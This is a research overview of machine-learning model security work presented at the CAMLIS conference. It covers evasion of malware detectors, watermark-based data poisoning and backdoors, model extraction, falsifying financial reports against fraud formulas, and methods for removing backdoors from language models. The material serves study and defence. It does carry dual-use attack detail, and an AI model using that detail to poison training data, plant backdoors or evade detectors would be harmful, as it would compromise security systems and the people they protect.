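# Research on the security of machine learning models at the CAMLIS conference

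## What CAMLIS is and how model security entered its programme

The Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) is a small American conference for people who use machine learning to protect computers and networks. It first met in 2017 and was held each autumn in Arlington, Virginia, from 2021 to 2025. A machine learning model is a program whose rules are learned from examples. Security companies rely on these models because one trained on millions of harmful and harmless files can often flag new malware (malicious software) before any analyst has looked at it. Most CAMLIS talks are about building such tools.

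These tools are also targets, because attackers who know that a model protects a victim's computer have good reason to study it. A minority of the work at CAMLIS deals with how they might attack such models and how to stop them. The talks and papers on this subject make up the conference's model security strand, which is not a formal track. In its call for submissions, CAMLIS (2019) described the meeting as single-track, meaning that everyone hears the same talks.

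### Founders, formats and editors

Keegan Hines and Hyrum Anderson founded CAMLIS. In *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, a post about the first meeting, Hines wrote that many conferences covered cybersecurity and many covered data science, but that the overlap was sparse and hard to find. About 100 people attended the meeting. CAMLIS's *2017 Presentations* lists eleven talks and a panel called "From Theory to Product". The titles cover clustering, network anomalies and malware classification, and none is about attacking a model.

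In its call, CAMLIS (2021) encouraged academics, staff of government and national laboratories, and data scientists who do security work in industry to take part. Eighteen of the nineteen talks in 2019 came from companies, many of them antivirus vendors, according to the employers listed in the programme (CAMLIS, 2019). The other came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

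In 2019, prospective CAMLIS speakers needed to submit only a title and an abstract of at most 500 words, and they could present work they had recently submitted elsewhere. CAMLIS began publishing proceedings in 2021. From then on, authors could submit full papers, which reviewers judged without knowing who wrote them and which could be published in the proceedings, or two-page extended abstracts, which could be accepted for a talk or poster but not published. Also in 2021, CAMLIS arranged for the journal *Digital Threats: Research and Practice* to consider accepted papers for a special issue (Samtani, Raff and Anderson, 2024, *Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*).

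CAMLIS's *CFP FAQ* (2025) states that the conference selects papers for the proceedings independently of talks. The proceedings can therefore include papers that were not given as talks, and some talks may have no paper, so a count of one is a poor guide to the other.

In 2025 the organisers added CAMLIS Red, a one-day workshop for practitioners. According to CAMLIS's *About* (2025), the workshop favours "operational field notes over research-motivated experiments". It invited talks of 15 or 20 minutes on field-tested systems, with topics such as AI-powered threat detection, defences for AI, and AI tools for red teams (who attack their own organisation to test it) and blue teams (who defend it). CAMLIS Red publishes no proceedings, which makes it harder to tell how much model security research ends up in working products, since the talks closest to practice leave no paper to check.

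Edward Raff of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton co-edited every volume of the main proceedings from 2021 to 2025. He edited the first, CAMLIS's *Proceedings of the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security* (2022), with Anderson, by then at Microsoft, and Sagar Samtani of Indiana University. Most of the later editors had already taken part in the conference. Lauren Deason, an editor in 2022 and 2023, spoke at the 2017 meeting. Rachel Allen of Nvidia and Ethan Rudd of Google were both on the 2019 programme. They edited the 2024 volume, CAMLIS's *Proceedings of the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security* (2025), with Raff and Samtani.

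### The attacks, on one malware detector

Suppose an antivirus company collects a large set *D* of files, labels each one harmful or harmless, and trains a detector on them. The detector *f* gives each file *x* a score between 0 and 1, and the company's product blocks the file if *f(x)* reaches a threshold *t*. Biggio's lecture slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples* (2022) sort attacks on such a system by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or with the finished model's input, and by whether the attack damages the model's integrity, its availability or the confidentiality of the information it holds.

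An **evasion attack** changes the file and leaves the detector as it is. The attacker has a ransomware program *x* that the product blocks, and searches for a version *x′* that does the same harm but has *f(x′)* below *t*. The altered file is called an adversarial example. Evasion is harder with software than with photographs because a few changed bytes can stop a program from running, while a few changed pixels barely alter a picture. Three of the 2019 talks dealt with evasion.

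**Data poisoning** happens before or during training. The attacker slips manipulated files into *D* so that the company trains a faulty detector. Crude poisoning raises the error rate on all files until the product is useless, while targeted poisoning aims to cause particular mistakes. Three researchers from the security company FireEye pointed out at CAMLIS (2019) that antivirus companies are exposed to poisoning because many gather samples from services to which the public can upload files.

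A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. The attacker might poison *D* with harmless files that all contain the same odd string of characters. The detector learns to associate the string with harmless files, so it scores any malware containing the string below *t*. Scores on all other files stay normal, so the company's usual accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Someone who can edit a finished model can also plant a backdoor in it directly. *ShadowLogic*, a 2025 CAMLIS paper, covers this method in language models.

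In **model extraction**, the attacker tries to copy the detector. They submit many files, record the score for each, and train a model *g* on those pairs until *g(x)* is close to *f(x)* for most files. A competitor can use the copy to get the product without paying for the research, and a malware author can use it to test evasions without the company seeing. *Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and extracted the knowledge needed for a particular task.

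**Membership inference** is the narrowest of the five. The attacker has one file and wants to know whether it was in *D*. Models are often a little more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, so an unusually confident score is some evidence that the file was in *D*. A malware author who inferred that their unreleased tool was in the training set would learn that the company had already found it.

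Biggio's scheme also includes attacks on availability, such as "sponge" inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. No title in the CAMLIS lists from 2017 to 2025 mentions them.

Whether any of these attacks succeeds depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The detector above might withstand someone who can only add bytes to the end of a finished program but fail against someone who can rebuild the program from its source code. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little without a specified threat model.

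Researchers argue more about the attacker's knowledge than about any other part of the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute exactly how each change to a file would move the score. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Biggio divides black-box attacks into query attacks, which work by trial and error against the real system, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model, defeats it with white-box methods, and hopes that the result also works on the real one. White-box attackers are rare outside laboratories, but a defence that survives them should also survive weaker attackers. An attacker who has extracted a good copy of the model also has close to white-box knowledge of it.

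### Counting the strand

A title counts as model security research here if it concerns attacking, testing or protecting a machine learning model. It does not count if the model is only a tool for catching or helping attackers. The totals exclude keynotes because the organisers invite them. The talk figures come from the lists for 2017 and 2019 and from CAMLIS's *2018 Presentations*, *2023 Presentations* and *2024 Presentations*. The paper figures come from two records in the dblp bibliography, *CAMLIS 2022* (2023) and *CAMLIS 2023* (2024), and from the 2025 volume, CAMLIS's *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*.

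| Year | Contributed talks on model security | Proceedings papers on model security |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 of 11 | no proceedings |
| 2018 | 2 of 19 | no proceedings |
| 2019 | 4 of 19 | no proceedings |
| 2021 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 0 of 8 |
| 2023 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| 2024 | 4 of 15 | – |
| 2025 | – | 6 of 14 |

A dash marks a missing count, not a zero. The table does not include 2026. It also has no row for 2020, because the conference website lists no meeting that year.

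Some titles are hard to classify. *ScamAgents*, in the 2025 proceedings, is about AI agents that simulate scam phone calls. The rule excludes it because the victims are people, but counting it as a test of a language model's safeguards would make the 2025 figure 7 of 14. Two talks from 2024 are also borderline. One is about running language models privately, and the other is about removing data from them and controlling access. Including both would make the 2024 figure 6 of 15.

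On the stricter count, the share of talks on model security rose only slightly after 2019, from 21 per cent that year to 28 per cent in 2023 and 27 per cent in 2024. With totals this small, a single talk moves the share by five to seven points. The four talks in 2019 ran back to back on the Friday afternoon. The keynotes did change, at least in 2023, when both were on model security. Shawn Richardson spoke about preparing for AI security incidents and Tom Goldstein about security problems in generative AI.

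The number of papers on model security rose from one in 2023 to six in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect a change in who writes papers. Only one of the five contributed talks on model security in 2023, *Model Leeching*, has a counterpart in the proceedings, compared with nine of the thirteen talks on other subjects. People working on model security were already at the conference that year but were mostly not publishing there. The proceedings also moved in 2025 from CEUR Workshop Proceedings to the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, a better-known venue for machine learning papers, which may have drawn in authors who would otherwise have given a talk and published elsewhere.

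### Explaining the growth

The organisers were inviting work on model security well before it took up much of the proceedings, so the calls for submissions did not cause its growth. In 2019 "Machine learning models as attack surface" was the last of eight areas of interest, and "Adversarial machine learning in the context of infosec" was one of seven suggested themes. Both phrases remained in the much longer lists of 2021. The 2025 text is shorter and includes "application and AI security" among its examples. "Attack surface" describes the model as one more thing an intruder can reach, like an open network port, while "AI security" is the name of a field with its own vendors and job titles. Read literally, the 2025 text is slightly narrower, since it covers experiments in applying machine learning *to* these kinds of security, and a plain attack on a model hardly fits that. The reviewers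 evidently read it more broadly, because they accepted *ShadowLogic*, which describes such an attack.

A more obvious candidate is the spread of language models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which certainly changed the subject of the model security talks. All four talks in 2019 concerned malware detectors. In 2023, three of the five concerned language models, including two on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input and the model follows them. All four talks in 2024 concerned language models, including one on PyRIT, a toolkit for probing generative AI for weaknesses. Without the talks on language models, there would have been only two on model security in 2023 and none in 2024.

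The papers fit this pattern less closely. Three of the six in 2025 have language models in their titles, counting one on models that also process images. Another examines AI red-teaming in general. The other two cover attacks on models used in financial reporting and the restoration of poisoned training examples, topics that could have appeared in 2019. Without the language model papers, 2025 would still have three papers on model security, while 2023 would have none.

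The other possible explanation is that people from the CAMLIS community moved into AI security jobs and brought their new work back to the conference. Bylines don't show whether people changed jobs, but they do show that several changed subject. Hines spoke in 2017 about tuning machine learning models and in 2024 about defending against prompt injection. Gary Lopez Munoz co-wrote a 2022 paper on the cost of malware analysis, then gave the 2023 talk on prompt injection attacks and defences and the 2024 talk on PyRIT. Tamás Vörös moved from web filtering in 2023 to backdoors in language models in 2024. People who had earlier brought work on other subjects to CAMLIS gave one of the five model security talks in 2023 and three of the four in 2024, and contributed to three of the six papers in 2025. Raff, Subhabrata Majumdar and Konstantin Berlin, who had worked on malware tagging at the antivirus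 company Sophos in 2019, are each named on one of those three papers.

Researchers did not all move in the same direction. Scott Coull, one of the FireEye researchers behind the 2019 poisoning talk, returned in 2025 with a paper on malware classifiers that keep learning. It is also hard to separate the effect of career changes from that of language models, because Hines, Lopez Munoz and Vörös all switched to language models or generative AI in 2023 or 2024. Job changes may explain why so much of this work came to CAMLIS rather than to another conference, but they are a weaker explanation of why the work existed.

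## Disguising inputs so that a classifier misses them

To evade a malware detector, an attacker searches for changes that bring a malicious program's score below the detection threshold without breaking the program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines a detector as robust against a given set of changes if no sequence of them turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

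Attackers can alter an image in any way that is small enough for it to look the same to a person. Malware authors can change as many bytes of a program as they like, because nobody looks at them, but the program must still perform its function, such as stealing passwords or encrypting the disk.

Detectors also usually score features computed from the file, such as its size or number of sections, rather than the file itself. An attacker who works out which feature values would get a low score may still be unable to build a working program that has them, because the feature calculation generally can't be reversed. Attacks on real files therefore proceed mostly by trial and error. Attackers can easily add useless material to a finished program, but removing something the program uses can require the source code, which people who rent malware from its makers may not have.

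Many malware detectors consist of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about features. Their scores jump at each question's cut-off value and stay flat in between, so even a white-box attacker has no slope to follow. Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame gave a talk on these models, "TreeHuggr", at CAMLIS in 2018. *TreeHuggr* (Filar, 2019), a talk with the same title at a USENIX event, described an algorithm that examines the cut-off values in every tree and looks for regions where the training data gave thin or conflicting evidence for a label. Most evasion research alters one malicious file until it passes, whereas Filar mapped the model's weak regions in general, which is more useful to a defender deciding where to collect more data. He demonstrated the method on EMBER, an open dataset of features from Windows programs.

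### Three malware experiments from 2019

David Elkind of the security company CrowdStrike studied one of the simplest changes, adding meaningless text to the end of a program. The program should run as before, but the added text changes its size and byte statistics, so a detector that relies on those features may classify it differently. In *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), Elkind reported that the winner of a contest at the hacker convention DEF CON that year had evaded every detector by adding text.

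Elkind's defence gives each training file *x* a "twin" *x̃*, which is the same file with random text added. A neural network turns each file into a list of internal numbers, its hidden representation *h*, before it reaches a verdict. Since the twins do the same thing, Elkind reasoned, they should have similar representations. He added a penalty for any gap between them to the quantity that training minimises:

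loss = classification loss + λ × ‖*h(x)* − *h(x̃)*‖

The weight λ sets how much the gap between twins' representations matters in training. Suppose training could produce any of three networks. Network A classifies best but represents twins very differently. Network B is slightly less accurate and represents them similarly. Network C gives every file the same representation, so its gap is zero, but it classifies no better than chance.

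| Network | Classification loss | Gap | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 5 | 0.205 | 0.25 | 5.20 |
| B | 0.22 | 1 | 0.221 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training favours the model with the lowest total. When λ is 0.001, that is A, so the penalty changes nothing. When λ is 0.01, it is B, which is slightly less accurate than A but has a much smaller gap. When λ is 1, it is C, which padding can't fool but which is useless as a detector.

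Elkind found a milder version of this trade-off on EMBER data. Penalty weights of about 0.01 or 0.001 improved the network, while larger ones made it worse overall. In a separate test, he added random text to malware that the network had caught, to try to evade detection. The penalised networks caught more of these altered files than the ordinary one at every weight he tried, including those that harmed detection in general. A developer who tested only resistance to padding could therefore choose too large a weight.

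Elkind tested the network against the same attack that he had trained it to resist. He expected the penalty to work against other kinds of filler too, but when he tried some, the software that extracts EMBER features could not read the altered files. CrowdStrike cautioned that the results had no bearing on how well its products work. Those products use different data and features.

Andy Applebaum of MITRE tried to disguise Meterpreter, a widely used remote-control tool that antivirus companies know well, from a malware detector. He used gym-malware, an open-source package in which a program learns to disguise files through reinforcement learning, by trying sequences of changes and getting a reward when one evades the detector. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by the package's developers, had reported substantial evasion rates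 that depended strongly on the dataset. Applebaum trained and tested the program only on versions of Meterpreter, partly to see whether it would do better by specialising.

An abstract in CAMLIS's *Program for Friday, October 25th* (2019) describes agents that altered files to evade a detector, and calls the results "underwhelming". An agent that learned only from the detector's answers and one given some extra information performed about as well as one that picked changes at random. Allowing 20 changes per file instead of 10 made no significant difference.

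This is evidence that the agent had learned little of use about Meterpreter. It also shows why such studies need a random baseline, without which any successful evasions could have been mistaken for the result of learning. The result does not show that the detector was robust. Applebaum found that many versions evaded it before the agent changed them, because of the options he had chosen when building them. One option meant to scramble the code made the detector more likely to flag a file, while others made it less likely to. When many files already evade detection, an agent has less room to improve on chance. The experiment also covered only one tool and one set of permitted changes, and a better search method might have found disguises that this one missed.

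Applebaum (2021) later described a defence in *Kipple*, a paper in the first CAMLIS proceedings. It kept a main classifier for ordinary malware and added others, each trained on a particular kind of disguised malware. Applebaum reported that this made evasion significantly harder, though not impossible, and worked better than retraining one classifier on disguised files. Retraining alone had given the gym-malware developers a modest gain, making a later attack 33 per cent less effective.

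Evan Yang of Intel built a ransomware detector that monitors what programs do instead of examining their files. He ran ransomware in isolated Windows systems, recorded how it read and wrote data, and trained classifiers on the sequences. The classifiers were over 98 per cent accurate and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.4 per cent of harmless samples, but a simply trained version performed poorly on live activity. Yang then wrote a simulated ransomware program that could mix harmless activity with its file encryption. After a minor change to its encryption pattern, the program easily evaded the detector.

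Yang's detector could be 98 per cent accurate and still easy to bypass because accuracy is an average over the samples he collected, which were not designed to defeat it. An attacker needs only one pattern that evades the detector and can then reuse it. Yang proposed retraining the detector on the simulator's output and repeating the cycle, with the simulator varying its behaviour in each round.

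### Fooling two financial formulas at once

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) applied evasion to company accounts instead of malware. They asked whether a struggling company could falsify its annual report to look more profitable to investors and less suspicious to regulators. The company writes the report, and the formulas that readers apply to it are public, so the attacker already has white-box access.

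The first formula is earnings per share, which is net income minus preferred dividends, divided by the number of shares. The second is the M-score, a weighted sum of eight accounting ratios that analysts have used since the 1990s to spot manipulated earnings. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The company wants higher earnings and a lower M-score, but the two tend to rise together. One of the eight ratios is net income minus cash from operations, divided by total assets, and it has a weight of 4.679. If a company invents income worth 2 per cent of its assets, without any matching cash, that term alone raises the M-score by about 0.09.

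As with malware, the altered input must remain valid. The figures must still balance, so a false entry in one account requires a matching change elsewhere. Raff and colleagues defined the permitted changes with accountants and a lawyer, and capped the change to any basic item at between 5 and 40 per cent. They note that real fraud has involved changes of more than 70 per cent.

The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most improves the attacker's goal and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. When the attacker has two goals, improving their average fails because the two measures can differ in scale by a factor of 1,000, and a huge gain on one can outweigh a loss on the other. This attacker needs to improve both, since no rise in earnings makes up for a greater risk of detection.

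The new method, the Maximum Violated Multi-Objective (MVMO) attack, decides at each step which goal needs more work:

1. It measures how far each score has moved from its original value, with signs set so that a negative number means progress.
2. It compresses each change Δ to sign(Δ) × log(|Δ| + 1), so that large movements on one scale do not swamp small ones on the other.
3. It weights the goals with the softmax function, which turns numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives the larger number the larger share. The goal that is doing worst therefore gets the most weight.
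4. It takes a step to improve the weighted total, returns to the permitted range and starts again.

Suppose the compressed change is −2 for earnings, which have improved, and +0.5 for the M-score, which has got worse. The softmax weights are about 0.08 and 0.92, so the next step works almost entirely on the M-score. If the values later reach −1.5 and −1, the weights become 0.38 and 0.62, and the next step works on both more evenly.

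Raff and colleagues tested the attack on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. MVMO achieved both goals in 49 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the cap. Standard attacks achieved both in 9 to 13 per cent of cases when they targeted earnings alone, 2 to 5 per cent when they targeted the M-score alone, and 2 to 4 per cent when they targeted the average of the two. The twentyfold improvement reported in the abstract is roughly right against the averaging attack, but the improvement over the best standard attack is between four and seven times.

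Two of the measures used make these results look more alarming than they are. An attempt counts as a success if the M-score falls at all, even if it stays above −1.78, so a "successful" report might still attract an investigation. The abstract describes companies inflating earnings by 100 to 200 per cent, but the authors calculate this change as the difference between two values divided by the average of their absolute values. Any move from a loss to a profit therefore counts as 200 per cent, however small the amounts.

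Raff and colleagues consider the formulas fairly robust, since attacks on deep learning models often have much higher success rates. They attribute this to the small number of ratios, which limits the attacker's options. They also note that their attack doesn't help with getting past auditors, journalists or questions from investors.

### How robust malware detectors are now

Recent work on malware also suggests that the choice of features matters a great deal. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated black-box attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware files that a detector had caught. In the table, robustness is the share of files for which every attack failed. Detection is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. All four rows are for random forests, a common type of decision-tree ensemble.

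| Version of the detector | Detection | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER features, no defence | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER features, also trained on disguised malware | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Only EMBER features that known attacks could not lower | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 features chosen by hand as hard to manipulate | 94.6% | 98.5% |

In this test, training on disguised malware did not reduce detection, while discarding fragile features made the classifier completely robust but lowered detection by one percentage point. Stronger guarantees can reduce detection much more. If attackers can only increase the chosen features, and the maliciousness score never falls when a feature increases, then adding material to malware cannot make the classifier label it benign. A neural network built this way on the 40 features was fully robust, but its detection score was only 69.0 per cent, compared with 89.9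 per cent for an ordinary network on the same features. The ordinary network also withstood every attack, but without a proof that it always would.

Even with a score of 100 per cent on 200 files, the true evasion rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. The attacks all relied on one software package, and the defences were trained on 1,033 disguised files, so the figures are little evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker with new methods. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single round of training on disguised malware often fails against attackers who adapt through reinforcement learning. It proposes training attacker and detector against each other repeatedly, similar to the cycle Yang recommended in 2019. Results from different papers are also hard to compare because, as Gimenez and colleagues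 observe, the field has no standard collection of Windows programs for such tests.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) note in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware* that detection systems increasingly combine machine learning with signatures, fixed patterns that identify known malware. Malware that fools the classifier may still match a signature, so the whole product can be harder to evade than the classifier alone. The researchers add that developers usually build the two parts separately and so miss chances to strengthen the whole against disguised programs.

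Vendors have published a little about their own products. Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky described on its website Securelist how they attacked the neural networks in their own anti-malware product and tested existing defences. The clearest public example of a hardened product is Microsoft's Windows Defender. In their 2018 talk *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Parikh and Treit explained how Microsoft combined varied models so that fooling one would not be enough, and discussed suspected tampering in data from over half a billion computers. Parikh's slides also compare models on the customer's computer with models in the cloud. A local model works without a connection, but an attacker can test disguises against it unobserved, whereas every attempt on a cloud model passes through Microsoft's servers. One example model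 in the slides has a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent, or one harmless file in a million, which leaves little room for a defence that makes detection less precise.

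## Tampering with training data or with the model itself

In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises each malicious file separately. Planting a backdoor takes more work at first, but the attacker can then get many different files past the detector by adding the same trigger to each.

An attacker can add a backdoor to a model through its training data, its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its computational graph (the list of operations in the model file that the computer runs).

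| Where the backdoor enters | What the attacker must control | Checks that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples that the developer collects | Searching the data for odd groups of examples before training |
| Weights | The training process, or the model file before the victim installs it | Comparing the weights with a trusted original, or studying activity inside the model |
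| Computational graph | The model file, with no need for training | Comparing the graph with a trusted original |

Poisoned training data also changes the model's weights. A company that downloads a trained model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to look for the effects of poisoning in the model itself.

### Poisoned malware feeds

The 2019 CAMLIS talk by Giorgio Severi, Jim Meyer and Scott Coull was about training data. Antivirus companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is hard to cover because it is so varied. Many companies therefore rely on public threat feeds such as VirusTotal, which label each file by running several antivirus engines on it. An outsider can submit chosen files to these feeds but cannot choose their labels.

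The attack's trigger is a "watermark", a combination of feature values that the attacker adds to harmless programs before uploading them, and later to malware. The engines correctly label the uploaded programs harmless, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify any labels.

A badly chosen watermark would have little effect, because the detector also weighs everything else in the file. To choose a good one, the researchers used SHAP values, which divide a model's score for a file among the file's features:

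score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is a baseline and every other φ is one feature's contribution. Positive values push the verdict towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "harmless". Suppose the baseline is 0, the file's size contributes −1.5, its number of sections +0.4 and its timestamp +0.1. The total is −1.0, which the model converts to a 27 per cent probability of malware. Adding up one feature's values over many files shows how much the model relies on that feature and in which direction it pushes the verdict.

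*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of watermark. The conspicuous kind combined influential features with values that were rare or that the model associated with neither verdict. The detector learned it easily because little other evidence contradicted it, but the poisoned files stood out. The blended kind copied a combination already common in harmless software.

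The main dataset was EMBER, whose training set contains 600,000 files, half of them harmless. A poisoning rate of 1 per cent means 6,000 files, or 2 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, an attacker able to change any eight of EMBER's 2,351 features could make a decision-tree detector miss over 97 per cent of the watermarked malware that a detector trained on clean data had caught. With 1,500 poisoned files, the detector still did worse than chance on such malware. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average. A neural network was harder to attack and required a larger watermark.

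Attackers who need working programs can alter fewer features. The researchers' tool could reliably alter only 17 in real Windows files. When the watermark was limited to those features and 6,000 files were poisoned, the decision-tree detector still caught 56 to 59 per cent of malware with a conspicuous watermark and 83 per cent of malware with a blended one. Only 61 to 66 per cent of the successfully watermarked malware samples kept their malicious function. If the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned files, an attacker would need to get a million of them into a training set of 100 million to match the 1 per cent tested on EMBER.

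### Filtering or repairing the data

Severi and colleagues tried three ways of removing poisoned files before training. They assumed the defender had the poisoned dataset and a small set of trusted files. The defender also knew the attacker would target influential features, but did not know the trigger. Each filter examined only the 32 most important features. Clustering looks for dense groups of similar files, spectral signatures flag files that lie far out along the data's main direction of variation, and an isolation forest flags files that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives results for the decision-tree detector when attacked with one of the two conspicuous watermarks. "Detection" is the share of watermarked malware caught after filtering and retraining.

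| Watermark (detection before filtering) | Filter | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files removed | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous (55.8%) | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 70.6% |
| Conspicuous (55.8%) | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 66.8% |
| Conspicuous (55.8%) | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Blended (83.2%) | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
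| Blended (83.2%) | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |
| Blended (83.2%) | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

The isolation forest defeated the conspicuous watermark but also removed about 4 per cent of the harmless files, and it barely affected the blended watermark. It also depended on searching the right features. When it searched all 2,351, it found only about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. However, a filter can be useful without finding every poisoned file. On the neural network, spectral signatures removed only 904 of the files with the blended watermark, yet detection rose from 85 to 97 per cent.

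Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) later used model explanations defensively, to clean poisoned malware datasets, in *Make Data Reliable*. Other defences work during training, and many rely on the assumption that a model learns poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that these defences perform poorly when few examples are poisoned, which is what a careful attacker would aim for.

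Filtering also throws away good data. In *PD-AutoR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed repairing poisoned examples instead. Their system detects altered examples and uses a neural network to restore the damaged parts before anyone trains a model on them. The network trains partly on the examples that need repair, an approach called transductive learning. The system is designed to work without knowledge of the attacker's method or trigger, though such a network would normally need some trustworthy examples to learn from. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues claim high accuracy in both detection and restoration, but they call the experiments preliminary and give no figures. Blended watermarks would be a hard test for the system, since their values are already normal for harmless files.

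### Disabling backdoors in a downloaded language model

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model, so many adapt one that others have shared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) calls this sharing a security risk and cites a 2025 finding that the number of examples attackers need to poison a model stays nearly constant, even for large models. If so, a bigger training set protects a language model less than it might protect a malware detector. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model altered to give false information appeared on a public repository and looked just like the real one.

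Ordinary performance tests are a weak check for backdoors. In experiments in the LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, backdoored models scored about the same as cleanly trained ones on three of four common benchmarks. Scores on the fourth, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10 points, but some were higher and others lower.

Vörös, Gelman and colleagues, in *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together*, a 2024 CAMLIS talk from the security company Sophos, proposed disabling backdoors without finding their triggers:

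1. The defender plants backdoors of their own in the suspect model, so that they know some of the triggers.
2. They record which neurons, the model's small computing units, are most active and influential when those backdoors operate.
3. They remove from this list the neurons that also matter for ordinary text.
4. They add random noise to the neurons that remain.

The defender needs access to the model's internals and some ordinary text, but not a clean copy of the model. The method relies on the attacker's backdoor using many of the same neurons as the defender's backdoor.

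Adding noise to about two in every 100,000 neurons in the Pythia model cut recall of the words in the backdoors' intended output to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 1.6 per cent. On Llama 2, recall fell to 5 per cent and LAMBADA accuracy fell by 3.5 per cent. Adding noise to randomly chosen neurons stopped the backdoors only by making the model useless.

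*LLMBotomy* (Vörös, 2024), an expanded version for the Black Hat Europe conference, showed why the third step is necessary. In one example, noise had garbled both a backdoor's output and an ordinary sentence about a television character. A low backdoor score can therefore mean that the model has stopped writing sensibly. Vörös also conceded that hundreds of backdoors in one model would be unrealistic, and asked whether the method depended on their number, the model's size or how an attacker had inserted them. The Sophos team had planted both the "attacker's" and the defender's backdoors, which may have made the two more alike than they would be in a real attack.

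### How far removal carries over to unknown backdoors

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) examined that similarity directly in six language models with up to eight backdoors each. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Removing either of two backdoors that controlled capital letters also disabled the French one. More training on ordinary text alone did not have this effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

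Removing one backdoor also worked against a second when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the second directly would have. In the model Gaperon 8B, removing a backdoor that the researchers had added late also weakened two from the model's original training. A defender who receives a compromised model and plants a test backdoor in it would be in a similar position. But every trigger was a string of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind. The method might not work against other kinds of trigger.

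In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against more varied triggers, including a single word, a phrase and a whole paragraph. The defender plants two backdoors of its own and trains the model to represent them similarly, until the attacker's trigger also tends to produce the defender's chosen response. Further training then replaces that response with normal answers. The defender needs some clean training data but no information about the attacker's trigger or its effect. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 95–99 per cent to 3–6 per cent, with no average loss of accuracy on the normal task. Ordinary retraining on clean data left the rate at about 90 per cent on two of the three models.

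Other methods need different resources. *Lethe* (2025) dilutes a backdoor by merging the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset. The method in *Plato's Form* (2026) learns what backdoors look like from pairs of clean and backdoored models, which must first be built. *Plato's Form* also reports that the method preserved the performance of clean models. This matters because a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor may apply the method to a clean one.

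Few studies properly measure how much a defence harms a model's performance. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight defences on poisoned image classifiers and on near-identical twins trained with almost no poisoned images. Seven of the defences lowered the clean twins' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of its twins. Two of the seven lowered accuracy more in the twins than in the poisoned models. The losses that Vörös and colleagues reported on LAMBADA may likewise be an effect that adding noise would have on any model. Testing clean copies of Pythia and Llama 2 would show whether this is the case.

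The usual measure of success can also mislead. The 2026 LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor...* re-examined two removal methods on models with a backdoor that made them refuse requests in a fixed sentence. The usual measure counted the backdoor as gone if that exact sentence disappeared, even when the model still refused in slightly different words. When success instead meant that the model gave good answers again, the better method's success rate fell from 95 to 46 per cent on Llama 2 and from 75 to 28 per cent on Qwen2.5. Bouger and colleagues also searched for exact sentences when they tested their two fixed-sentence backdoors, although those were the ones that mostly survived.

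### A backdoor in the list of operations

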